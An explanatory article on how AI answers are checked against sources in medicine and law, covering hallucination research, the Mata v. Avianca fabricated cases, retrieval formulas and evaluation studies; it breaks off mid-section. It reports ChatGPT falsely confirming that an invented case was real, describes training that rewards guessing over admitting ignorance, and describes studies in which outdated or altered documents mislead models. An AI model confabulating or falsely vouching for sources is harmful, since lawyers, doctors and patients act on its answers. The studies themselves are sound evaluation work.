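# Checking AI advice against sources: how retrieval, citation and claim checking work, and how well they work in medicine and law

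## Why AI advice is checked against sources

Large language models are computer programs that produce text after training on very large collections of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about drugs, symptoms, leases and lawsuits. A model can answer from its training alone, which researchers call a closed-book answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system around the model looks up relevant documents and supplies them with the question, so that the model answers from them. Developers often add citations to RAG systems, and sometimes a step that checks the finished answer.

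All of this costs time and money. Developers bother with it because closed-book answers can be false while reading exactly like true ones.

### How a model comes to invent a fact

During pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns which strings of words are probable. Much of language follows patterns that models learn well, which is why they rarely misspell words. But a person's birthday can't be inferred from their name or career, so if the date appeared only once in the training data, or never, the model can only produce a plausible date.

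Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and the wrong year.

Their paper proves that errors of this kind would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to sort it: any statement to which the model gives more than a threshold probability counts as valid. Then, for a model fresh from pretraining,

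error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are at the threshold. For birthdays, the ratio is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and δ is small too. So a model that cannot tell true dates from false ones will often write false ones. A related result is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

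Legal and medical references are full of arbitrary facts, like birthdays, such as the page on which a law report prints a case or the name of a drug trial's fourth author. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the model gave a fabricated citation, meaning a title that matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97.1% of the time but the author list only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model typically kept the true first author and made up the others. This is roughly what the birthday argument predicts,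 though the study did not test for causes.

The figures behind the average range from 10.2% for one model to 98.4% for another, and the newest model in the test dates from May 2026. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), but they gave the models a different task, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show a trend.

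Kalai and colleagues argue that later training tends to teach models to guess, though it could in principle teach them to admit ignorance. Their reason is that most of the tests on which developers compete give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. In the Topaz study, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer 52.1% of the time and had the lowest fabrication rate of all the models, but 21.3% of the references it did offer were fabricated. All but one of the other models declined less than 3% of the time.

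### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known references invented by AI came from a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata sued after a metal serving cart injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that covers injuries on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". He asked it for case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases, and it produced an answer each time.

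Six of the decisions did not exist, and Judge P. Kevin Castel examined them in detail in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* named three real federal judges, but its docket number came from one other case and its page reference from another. Schwartz had looked for the full text and failed to find it. When he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case existed and was available on the two main commercial databases, Westlaw and LexisNexis. Asking a closed-book model to confirm a case is not a reliable check, because the model can invent the confirmation as easily as the case.

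Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty for bad faith on Schwartz, on the colleague who had signed the filing without reading any of the cited cases, and on their firm. He noted that matters would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up as soon as Avianca questioned the cases. Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

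Clients, doctors and patients can act on a false AI answer before anyone corrects it. Schwartz had an opponent with a law library and a judge who checked his sources, but a client who reads a chatbot's account of an eviction notice has neither. A doctor can search for a paper but may not have time to read it between appointments, and a patient may not be able to tell whether the paper applies to their condition.

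### Three tests for a cited claim

*Mata* drew wide attention to citations of nonexistent sources, but a citation can also fail in less obvious ways. A reader needs to know whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the claim (states or implies it), and whether the claim is correct and applies to the case at hand.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial legal research tools, illustrates the difference with hypothetical answers to whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The table shows three of those answers alongside *Varghese* and a real answer from one of the tools.

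| Answer | Source exists? | Source supports the claim? | Claim correct and applicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* | Yes | No | Yes |
| No such right exists | None given | None given | No |
| Abortion laws must meet the "undue burden" standard, citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bankruptcy pauses the deadline to sue, citing *Varghese* | No | No | The citation is no evidence either way |

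*Obergefell* is the 2015 decision that recognised the right of same-sex couples to marry. *Miranda* is about police questioning, so an answer that cites it for that right is true but misgrounded, meaning that the source is real but has nothing to do with the claim. A reader who already knows the law might not notice the wrong citation, while others would come away with a true belief but no valid source for it.

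The abortion answer came from Lexis+ AI, a tool made by LexisNexis. *Reynolds* is a real case that no court has overturned, and it describes the undue burden standard. But that standard comes from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer was faithful, meaning it followed from the text the system had retrieved, but it was wrong about the law.

People use the word "hallucination" for different failures, so a hallucination rate means little without a definition. Kalai and colleagues use the word to mean a plausible falsehood. Magesh and colleagues count any answer that is false or falsely claims that a source supports it. They also report that an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". They point out that,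 on the narrowest reading, a tool could fit that description by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

Each test also takes a different kind of work. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, notes that a free lookup tool can catch a case that doesn't exist. Checking whether a real case supports the point means reading it carefully, and checking whether it is still good law takes a citator, a database that records what later courts did to it. Magesh and colleagues think that misused real sources may be more dangerous than invented ones, because they are harder to spot. The lawyers' filing in *Mata* contained both. Castel found that, apart from one case and part of another, even the real decisions it cited did not support the lawyers' points.

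### From open-book research to chatbots that search

The idea of letting a model consult documents predates ChatGPT. Researchers working on question answering had been comparing closed-book models with "open-book" systems, which search a collection of text first. Early open-book systems such as ORQA and REALM copied their answers out of the documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave RAG its name and let the model write an answer in its own words. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a retriever, the part of the system that picks passages, together with a model that writes. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages *z*:

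p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The system scores an answer by multiplying the retriever's relevance rating for each passage by the probability of the answer given that passage, then adding up the results. On a standard set of questions that people had typed into Google, it gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best closed-book model in the comparison. It could also take in new facts from a new copy of Wikipedia, without retraining.

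When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, because it could draw on what the model had learned in training. That sometimes helps, but it also means that an answer from a RAG system may not come from the documents at all.

The next step was to let models browse and to show people what they had found. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a version of GPT-3 at OpenAI to search with Bing, follow links and save quotations as references, because the people rating its answers for accuracy could check a quotation much more easily than they could research the question themselves. At DeepMind, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, which backed each answer with a word-for-word extract from a web page. On a set of factual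 questions, raters judged its answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time, and 90% of the time once the system could decline the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues warn in the abstract that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". On questions designed to trip up a model with popular misconceptions, GopherCite could find a supporting quotation for a false answer.

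In 2021, it took a research team to make a language model search the web and cite its sources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer this as a setting to developers who build on their models.

- With OpenAI's tool the model can choose whether to search, and by default the answer contains inline citations. Developers can see the full list of pages the model consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites, and can restrict the search to chosen sites. One of the company's own examples limits a diabetes question to PubMed, the US Food and Drug Administration and a few other health sites.
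- Anthropic's *Web search tool* always attaches citations, each with up to 150 characters of the source text. Claude decides when to search, and answers "established facts" directly.
- Google's Gemini judges whether a search could improve the answer, then links stretches of its text to web pages.

In all three, a chatbot with search available may still give a closed-book answer. Invented references also persist in models that can search the web, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

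### Five stages, and one question to follow through them

Suppose a patient who takes lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, hurts their back and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for the pain. People ask this sort of question every day, but it is harder than it looks because the answer depends on both drugs and on the particular patient. A system that checks its advice against sources would handle the question in five stages.

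1. Retrieve. The retriever searches the web or a medical collection for passages that bear on the question. Here it needs text about ibuprofen and lisinopril together, and pages about either drug alone are much easier to match.
2. Answer or decline. The model writes an answer from the passages, or replies that they do not settle the matter.
3. Cite. The system ties each claim in the answer to the passage that is meant to support it.
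4. Check. A verifier, which may be another model or a simpler program, compares the claims with their sources and flags those that lack support.
5. Hand over. The patient reads the answer, perhaps opens a link, and decides whether to take the tablet or ring a pharmacist first.

Real products merge these stages or leave some out. The steps that Anthropic and Google list for their search tools end with the cited answer and include no separate check before the user sees it. The model may also skip retrieval when asked whether a common painkiller is safe, if it treats the answer as established fact.

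The three tests apply to the final answer the patient reads. Suppose that answer recommends ibuprofen and links to a real page that recommends it for adults with back pain. If the page never mentions lisinopril, the citation is accurate but the patient's question is still unanswered.

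## Finding the sources

The rest of the system can only work with the sources that the retriever finds. For a question about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, the retriever can rank a page about ibuprofen alone first, even when the collection also has a page about taking the two together. Following a question through the retriever step by step shows why.

### Splitting documents and indexing the pieces

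The system first cuts each document into passages. The crudest method cuts after a fixed number of characters. A better method cuts at paragraph breaks where possible, then at full stops, then at spaces, so it splits fewer sentences. Short passages allow precise matches but leave out the surrounding text. For example, a warning not to combine a drug "with the medicines below" is useless if the list of medicines is in the next passage.

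This problem is severe with contracts. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, cut legal documents into 500-character passages and searched them for answers to questions about particular agreements. For questions about non-disclosure agreements, searches of a pool of 362 documents returned passages from the wrong document more than 95% of the time. One question asked whether the company Evelozcity let the other party develop similar information independently, and the top result was the title of a different company's agreement. Non-disclosure agreements share most of their wording, and a single clause rarely names the parties.

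A simple remedy was to have a language model write a summary of about 150 characters for each document and add it to the start of every passage from that document. This roughly halved the proportion of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document. Summaries designed with legal experts to highlight how contracts differ did no better than generic ones.

Next, the system indexes the passages so that it does not have to scan all of them for every question. A keyword index lists, for each word, the passages that contain it and how often it appears in each. An embedding index stores a list of numbers for each passage, called its embedding. A neural network computes embeddings so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

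### Turning the question into a query

Patients and reference books use different words. A patient asks about ibuprofen and lisinopril, while a guideline may refer only to the drug families they belong to, NSAIDs and ACE inhibitors. Many systems therefore rewrite the question before searching. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025), "best imaging for breast pain" becomes a query for "breast pain" or its medical name, "mastalgia", combined with any of several words for imaging.

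Rewriting a question can also add details the patient left out. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) describes a system for people who have just left hospital. The system splits a message about several problems into separate questions and uses the patient's record to work out what words like "it" refer to. If a patient who takes lisinopril asks only "can I take ibuprofen?", the system needs access to the prescription to include lisinopril in the search.

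### Scoring the passages

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 passages, including these four, which are invented for illustration:

- The answer: "NSAIDs can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys in patients on ACE inhibitors."
- The wrong drug pair: "Ibuprofen is usually safe for back pain in adults who take levothyroxine for hypothyroidism."
- Ibuprofen alone: "Ibuprofen can relieve back pain, and adults should take it with or after food."
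- Lisinopril alone: "Lisinopril lowers blood pressure, and its common side effects include dizziness and a cough."

The standard formula for keyword search is BM25, short for "best matching 25". It adds up a score for each query word that appears in the passage, and rare words count for more. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, give it in this form:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) / [f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl)]

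IDF(t) = log(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5))

- q is the query and d is the passage. The sum Σ runs over every word t in the query.
- N is the number of passages in the collection, and n(t) is the number that contain t. IDF stands for inverse document frequency. It is near zero for a word found in almost every passage and large for a rare one.
- f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d. The fraction levels off as f grows, so a tenth mention of ibuprofen adds much less than the first.
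- |d| is the length of the passage, and avgdl is the average length in the collection.
- k₁ controls how quickly repeated words stop adding to the score, and b controls how far the formula corrects for length. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) gives 1.5 and 0.75 as typical values.

Suppose the query is "ibuprofen lisinopril safe back pain", and that 100 passages contain "ibuprofen", 50 "lisinopril", 2,000 "safe", 1,000 "back" and 1,500 "pain". With natural logarithms, the words' IDFs are 4.60, 5.29, 1.61, 2.30 and 1.90. Each of the four passages has 14 words. If that is also the average length, a query word that occurs once adds 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4, of its IDF to a passage's score. The passage about the wrong drug pair contains every query word except "lisinopril", so it scores 0.4 × (4.60 + 1.61 + 2.30 + 1.90) = 4.16. The passage with the answer contains none of the query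 words, so it scores zero.

If the system adds "NSAIDs", "ACE" and "inhibitors" to the query, and these words occur in 200, 100 and 300 passages, the answer scores 4.81 and moves to the top. Yang and colleagues built a system that expands queries this way. A language model proposes words that a good source would probably contain, and the system discards any that are too common or missing from the collection, then runs a single BM25 search. On average over ten retrieval benchmarks, it beat the embedding-based retrievers they compared it with.

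Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. It usually relies on cosine similarity, defined in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) as

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the embeddings of the query and the passage. The dot product q · d multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and ‖d‖ is the same for d. If q were (1, 2) and d were (2, 1), the similarity would be 4/5, or 0.8. The maximum is 1, for embeddings that point in the same direction.

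An embedding can place "NSAIDs" close to "ibuprofen" although the words share no sequence of letters. But it represents the whole passage as one list of numbers, and changing one drug's name may barely change that list. A passage about the wrong pair of drugs can therefore still rank first, as it does in the table. The BM25 scores there are calculated from the formula, and the other two columns are made up.

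| Passage | BM25 | Cosine similarity | Reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug pair | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Ibuprofen alone | 3.52 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Lisinopril alone | 2.12 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| The answer | 0 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Neither method is always better. On a benchmark of Chinese court cases, *When Rules Learn* (2026) found that BM25 retrieved more of the relevant cases than three embedding models, two of them trained on legal text. *RARE* (2026) found embeddings ahead in all four domains it tested, though their lead was smaller where passages overlapped heavily. When Reuter and colleagues combined the two methods, they retrieved fewer passages from the wrong contract, but precision and recall within the text got worse.

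### Reranking and the final cut

A reranker scores the question and a passage together, so it is more likely to detect that the passage is about levothyroxine. The usual kind, a cross-encoder, has to run once for every passage, which *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026) identifies as its main limitation. Systems therefore rerank only a shortlist from the faster search. In the table, the reranker puts the answer first, but it can do so only if the answer is on the shortlist. The top three passages by cosine similarity include the answer, but the top three by BM25 do not.

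Finally, the system passes the best few passages, a number called k, to the model that will write the answer. A larger k makes it more likely that the right passage is included, but also adds more irrelevant text. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that in a medical system with k set at 16, the raw passages distracted the model. The developers added a step that keeps only the facts relevant to the gap in the model's knowledge and condenses them into five to eight points.

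### Searching in rounds

If a search agent's first query fails, it can try again with different words. In the loop described in *AgentIR* (2026), a language model determines what information it still needs, sends a query to the retriever and processes the results, then either sends another query or answers. For the ibuprofen question, the first search might return a general page that calls ibuprofen an NSAID. The agent can then include "NSAID" in its second query and find the passage that the first search missed.

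Some agents use their own uncertainty to decide what to search for. The medical system in *From Conflict to Consensus* (2026) drafts several answers, looks for where they disagree and writes new queries to settle the disagreements, for up to eight rounds. If it approves ibuprofen in one draft and warns about the kidneys in another, its next search will be about kidneys. If every draft contains the same mistake, though, there is no disagreement to prompt a search.

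More searching does not always improve results in proportion to the extra work. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) found that hard questions require revised queries, but that adding every result in full to the model's input made it longer without a comparable gain in accuracy. Yang and colleagues argue that agents waste rounds learning a collection's vocabulary by trial and error. On 232 hard questions over 25.6 million Wikipedia documents, their single search outperformed agents that could browse for up to 100 turns, though its top 100 results still included only 36% of the right pages.

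### What a missed passage costs

Researchers measure this kind of failure with recall at k:

recall@k = relevant documents among the top k results / all relevant documents in the collection

In the ibuprofen example, only one passage answers the question. With k = 2, recall is 0 for both keyword and embedding search. With k = 3, recall rises to 1 for embedding search but stays at 0 for keyword search.

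A model cannot cite a passage it never receives. It may still produce the right answer from its training, but it will have to cite another source or none. If the search misses a warning about kidneys, for example, a verifier that compares the answer only with the retrieved passages can't detect the omission. The system has to search again to find the warning.

The formula requires someone to decide which documents are relevant. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), medical experts checked whether passages contained the statements that an adequate answer must include. For *CANLEGALRAGBENCH*, Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues (2026) asked law students and a paralegal to find relevant Canadian cases for 532 questions, using ordinary research tools such as Westlaw. A language model had written the questions from real court decisions, half in a lawyer's style and half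 in a layperson's. Gemini then drafted an answer to each question from the chosen cases for the annotators to check and edit.

The collection held only 1,117 documents, with about six relevant to each question on average, but the best of 46 retrieval set-ups reached a recall at 10 of only 0.456. That set-up searched in three rounds, using each draft answer to improve the next query. BM25 reached at most 0.193. Larger passages generally gave better results, while reranking helped some set-ups and hurt others.

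Low recall need not ruin an answer, since a lawyer can often make a point with two cases out of six. To measure its effect, Zhao and colleagues had three models answer every question twice, once using passages retrieved from the whole collection and once using passages retrieved only from the cases that the annotators had chosen. The researchers then split each answer into claims and used another model to count how many matched the expert's answer and how many the supplied documents supported.

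| Model | Matched expert, right documents | Matched expert, retrieved documents | Supported, right documents | Supported, retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 43% | 78% | 77% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 49% | 80% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 58% | 42% | 75% | 71% |

Ordinary retrieval lowered the models' agreement with what the expert had written by 14 to 16 points, but it lowered their answers' support from the documents they were given by only 2 to 5 points. Checking the answers against the retrieved passages would therefore miss most of the drop in agreement.

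The gap probably exaggerates the harm. An answer built on different but equally good cases loses marks, and when experts reviewed the retrieved documents for 30 questions, they found relevant ones that the answer key had left out. A claim can also count as a mismatch without being false. Of 25 unmatched claims that Qwen made when given the right documents, 20 were too detailed or irrelevant, and two were hallucinations. The models are also small or no longer recent, and a stronger one might give better answers from poor search results.

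### Similar wording, different case

A retriever ranks passages by similarity, but a source's relevance in law or medicine can depend on a detail that hardly affects the score. One of the Canadian questions came from someone whose former partner kept entering their home uninvited, even after the police got involved. Two of the set-ups returned a murder case in which police had entered a suspect's trailer without permission. Both texts involve the police and an unwelcome entry into a home, but the legal issues have little in common.

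Jurisdiction is another such detail. Zhao and colleagues found an answer that attributed a decision of the British Columbia Supreme Court to the courts of Yukon, apparently to suit the question. In medicine, the detail may be who the patient is. *PICOs-RAG* (2025) describes a standard system that was asked about nasal congestion and retrieved the case of a 69-year-old man with pneumonia.

Near-duplicate passages make this worse. When *RARE* compared three fields, the legal passages resembled one another most and the patents least. One strong embedding model scored 41% for law and 63% for patents on *RARE*'s measure of recall. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that two passages can cover the same topic while only one legally supports the answer. It proposes training the retriever to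 look for passages that imply a claim instead of passages on the same subject. A simpler safeguard is to label every passage with its jurisdiction or patient group and filter by those labels before scoring, but this depends on the labels being correct.

### Superseded guidelines and overruled cases

A similarity search can miss a document that overrides an older one, because the two may use quite different words. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of a question about whether a drug's approval is still valid. The approval document matches the question closely and the recall notice does not, so the search returns the approval.

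Bacellar tested this on US Supreme Court decisions and on records from the Food and Drug Administration. A search passed if its top five results led to the right answer and included a later document for every superseded one. Embedding search passed 17.2% of the time on the court decisions and 6.4% on the drug records. Adding a second step that looks for later documents overriding the first results raised these rates to 92.6% and 77.4%. The court test consisted of overruled cases, so the 17.2% rate doesn't apply to legal questions in general. The second step also needs reliable information about which document overrides which, which a citator provides for case law.

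An outdated source can cause a model to abandon a correct answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of official positions in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One was the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies. They picked questions that a model answered correctly with no documents, then asked again with an outdated document attached. When the document carried only a neutral label with its year, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the instructions also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given a single outdated document.

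This is a problem for developers, because telling a model to trust its documents over its memory is a natural way to stop it inventing things. Giving the model the relevant dates made little difference, but when Ahmed and colleagues explicitly stated when the old advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases they tried. Reranking in favour of newer documents reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10 points, provided the dates were accurate. However, an old guideline may still be in force, so a record of when each piece of guidance lapsed would be more useful than its publication date.

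### Papers with invented references

A recent, relevant paper from a respected archive can still contain fabricated references. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who was also first author of the test of 26 models described earlier. His team used software to scan about 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026. The software checked 97.1 million references and identified 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the co-authors works.

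That is roughly one reference in 24,000, but the rate is rising. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers cited at least one nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The true numbers may be higher. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the audit left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. According to Practical Neurology, the team estimated how often its software was right to flag a reference, but not how many fabricated references it missed. The team also could not determine the cause. The possible causes it mentions are paper mills, which are businesses that produce fake research, deliberate misconduct, and careless use of AI. The sharpest rise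 began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools became common, which is consistent with careless use of AI but does not prove it.

A RAG system can retrieve a real paper that cites fake references. Its answer can quote that paper accurately and pass the tests of existence and support, even though part of the paper's argument has no real source. In one article, 18 of the 30 references were fake, and some of those had already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews, which doctors use to guide care. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. Searching for a cited title is the simplest check for a fabricated citation, but it becomes less reliable as fake references spread, because the search may find the invented title in another paper's reference list. One bad reference doesn't make a paper's findings false, but ranking papers by similarity score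 doesn't favor those with sound references.

### Curated collections and the open web

Developers can limit a retriever to chosen documents or let it search the web. The system in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) searches only guidelines from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a different medical system, reports that a NICE-based system reached 99.5% faithfulness and cut unsafe responses by 67%. Those are strong results, but faithfulness to a guideline helps only while the guideline is current, and the researchers downloaded their copies on 16 July 2025. Adding sources does not always help. In a preliminary test for *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning*, adding Wikipedia to a collection of research abstracts and textbooks brought in noise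 and did not improve accuracy.

A curated collection may lack the right document, and the documents it does contain are not always reliable. For example, the papers in the Lancet audit came from a managed archive, and legal databases keep overruled cases because lawyers still need to read them. The open web covers more and can be more up to date, but it mixes official guidance with advertising, old copies and guesswork.

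*Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* describes a system that first searches the hospital's own protocols and verified guidelines. If those don't cover the question, it searches an approved list of medical and government websites, and PubMed for trials and reviews from the past five years. The age limit is crude because it excludes older trials whose findings are still valid and keeps recent ones that later work has overturned.

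None of these papers compares the advice the same system gives when it searches a curated collection and when it searches the open web, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement. For a question about a common pair of drugs, such as ibuprofen and lisinopril, a maintained drug reference is the better place to start. For a drug recalled yesterday, last month's copy of that reference could be dangerous, so the system needs access to the regulator's website.

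## Answering from the sources, or declining to answer

The system puts the retrieved passages in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a typical prompt for medical questions. It instructs the model to answer only from the supplied documents, cite each claim by document number and not speculate. If the documents don't contain enough information, the model should reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources". Ten numbered passages follow these instructions, and then the question.

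The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the prompt and the answer so far. A passage about kidney damage in the prompt, for example, makes the word "kidneys" more likely. But the computation also draws on what the model learned in training, and developers can't switch that off. Instructing the model to use only the documents therefore makes outside knowledge less likely to appear in the answer but doesn't rule it out.

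### One passage at a time, or all together

The first RAG system read each passage separately. The formula that Lewis and colleagues used, written out token by token, is

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_1 … y_i−1)

This is the weighted sum given earlier. Here p(z | x) is the retriever's relevance rating for passage z, and Π multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, y_i, given that passage.

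Suppose the question is whether the patient on lisinopril can take ibuprofen. The retriever gives a weight of 0.6 to a page about ibuprofen alone and 0.4 to a passage that warns against taking NSAIDs with ACE inhibitors. The model's probability of answering "yes" is 0.9 with the first passage and 0.1 with the second. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the system would probably approve the tablet because the general page has more weight than the warning.

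A second version of the formula moves the sum inside the product, so each token can draw on a different passage. When this version wrote a quiz clue about an author's novels, one passage supplied the start of *The Sun Also Rises* and another the start of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, though, no passage stood out from the others. The model seemed to be finishing the titles from memory, and a version without documents could also complete "The Sun".

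Most current systems have dropped the sum. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, showed that simply placing documents in front of the input of an unmodified model worked well. *RA-DIT* (2023) still ran one prompt per passage and mixed the outputs by relevance, partly because long prompts did not fit. A system like Bal and Puhan's puts all k passages in one prompt:

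p(y | x) = Π_i p(y_i | x, z_1, …, z_k, y_1 … y_i−1)

This lets the model compare passages and treat a warning about a drug combination as outweighing general advice about one of the drugs, which a weighted sum can't do. In Bal and Puhan's data, 99.2% of the questions needed information from more than one passage.

The new formula also drops the explicit weight that the old one gave every passage, so nobody can read off how much each passage contributed to the answer. Lewis and colleagues trained the retriever and the model together, so that the retriever learned to favour passages that made the right answer more probable. Developers now often skip this joint training and pair a ready-made retriever with a model that someone else trained.

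### How an answer departs from good passages

**A model can answer from memory even after retrieving a document.** *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a system that retrieves a guideline and correctly recommends a heart drug, but then says the drug cut the number of events by 38%. That figure came from the system's training, and the trial showed 14%. A doctor who believed the larger figure might monitor the patient less closely.

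Older studies disagreed about how often models follow a document that contradicts what they learned in training. Models ignored the document about 47% of the time in a 2021 study, but followed it about 96% of the time in a 2024 study. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that the difference came from the documents. The 2021 study swapped one name in a passage and left the rest unchanged, so the result read oddly, while the 2024 passages were fluent throughout. The newer models may also have been more likely to follow documents in general.

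Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, each preceded by a false statement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the falsehood 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, these figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The models accepted false statements about well-known subjects less often. When Llama 4 Maverick had given its own answer first, it accepted the false statement for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects and 53.8% of the best known.

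So a model that tells a patient ibuprofen is fine, and only then searches, may be less likely to accept a warning than one that searches first. Facts that change may be a particular problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents influenced models least on such facts, which are the ones it matters most to look up. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but used questions about facts that rarely change.

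Deferring to sources has its own dangers, as the tests with outdated documents showed. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about treatments from expert reviews of clinical trials. They replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, another drug, an everyday object or a poison. The nine models they tested mostly treated the altered trials as genuine. One model's response suggested that a "SIM card" might be some flat, absorbable material. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, more than 13 percentage points higher than for the real treatments. The wording of the questions, which asked what "these studies" showed, partly excuses these results, but a doctor who read that heroin had improved a patient's health would say that something was wrong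 with the study.

**Irrelevant passages can stop a model from answering correctly.** Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study of six models on questions they could answer correctly without a passage. In over 60% of cases, they no longer gave the correct answer once a passage was added, even an unrelated one. For example, a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* may fail to do so when given a passage about medieval poetry.

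**The answer merges two sources.** Take two of the invented passages from the retrieval example:

- "Ibuprofen is usually safe for back pain in adults who take levothyroxine for hypothyroidism."
- "Lisinopril lowers blood pressure, and its common side effects include dizziness and a cough."

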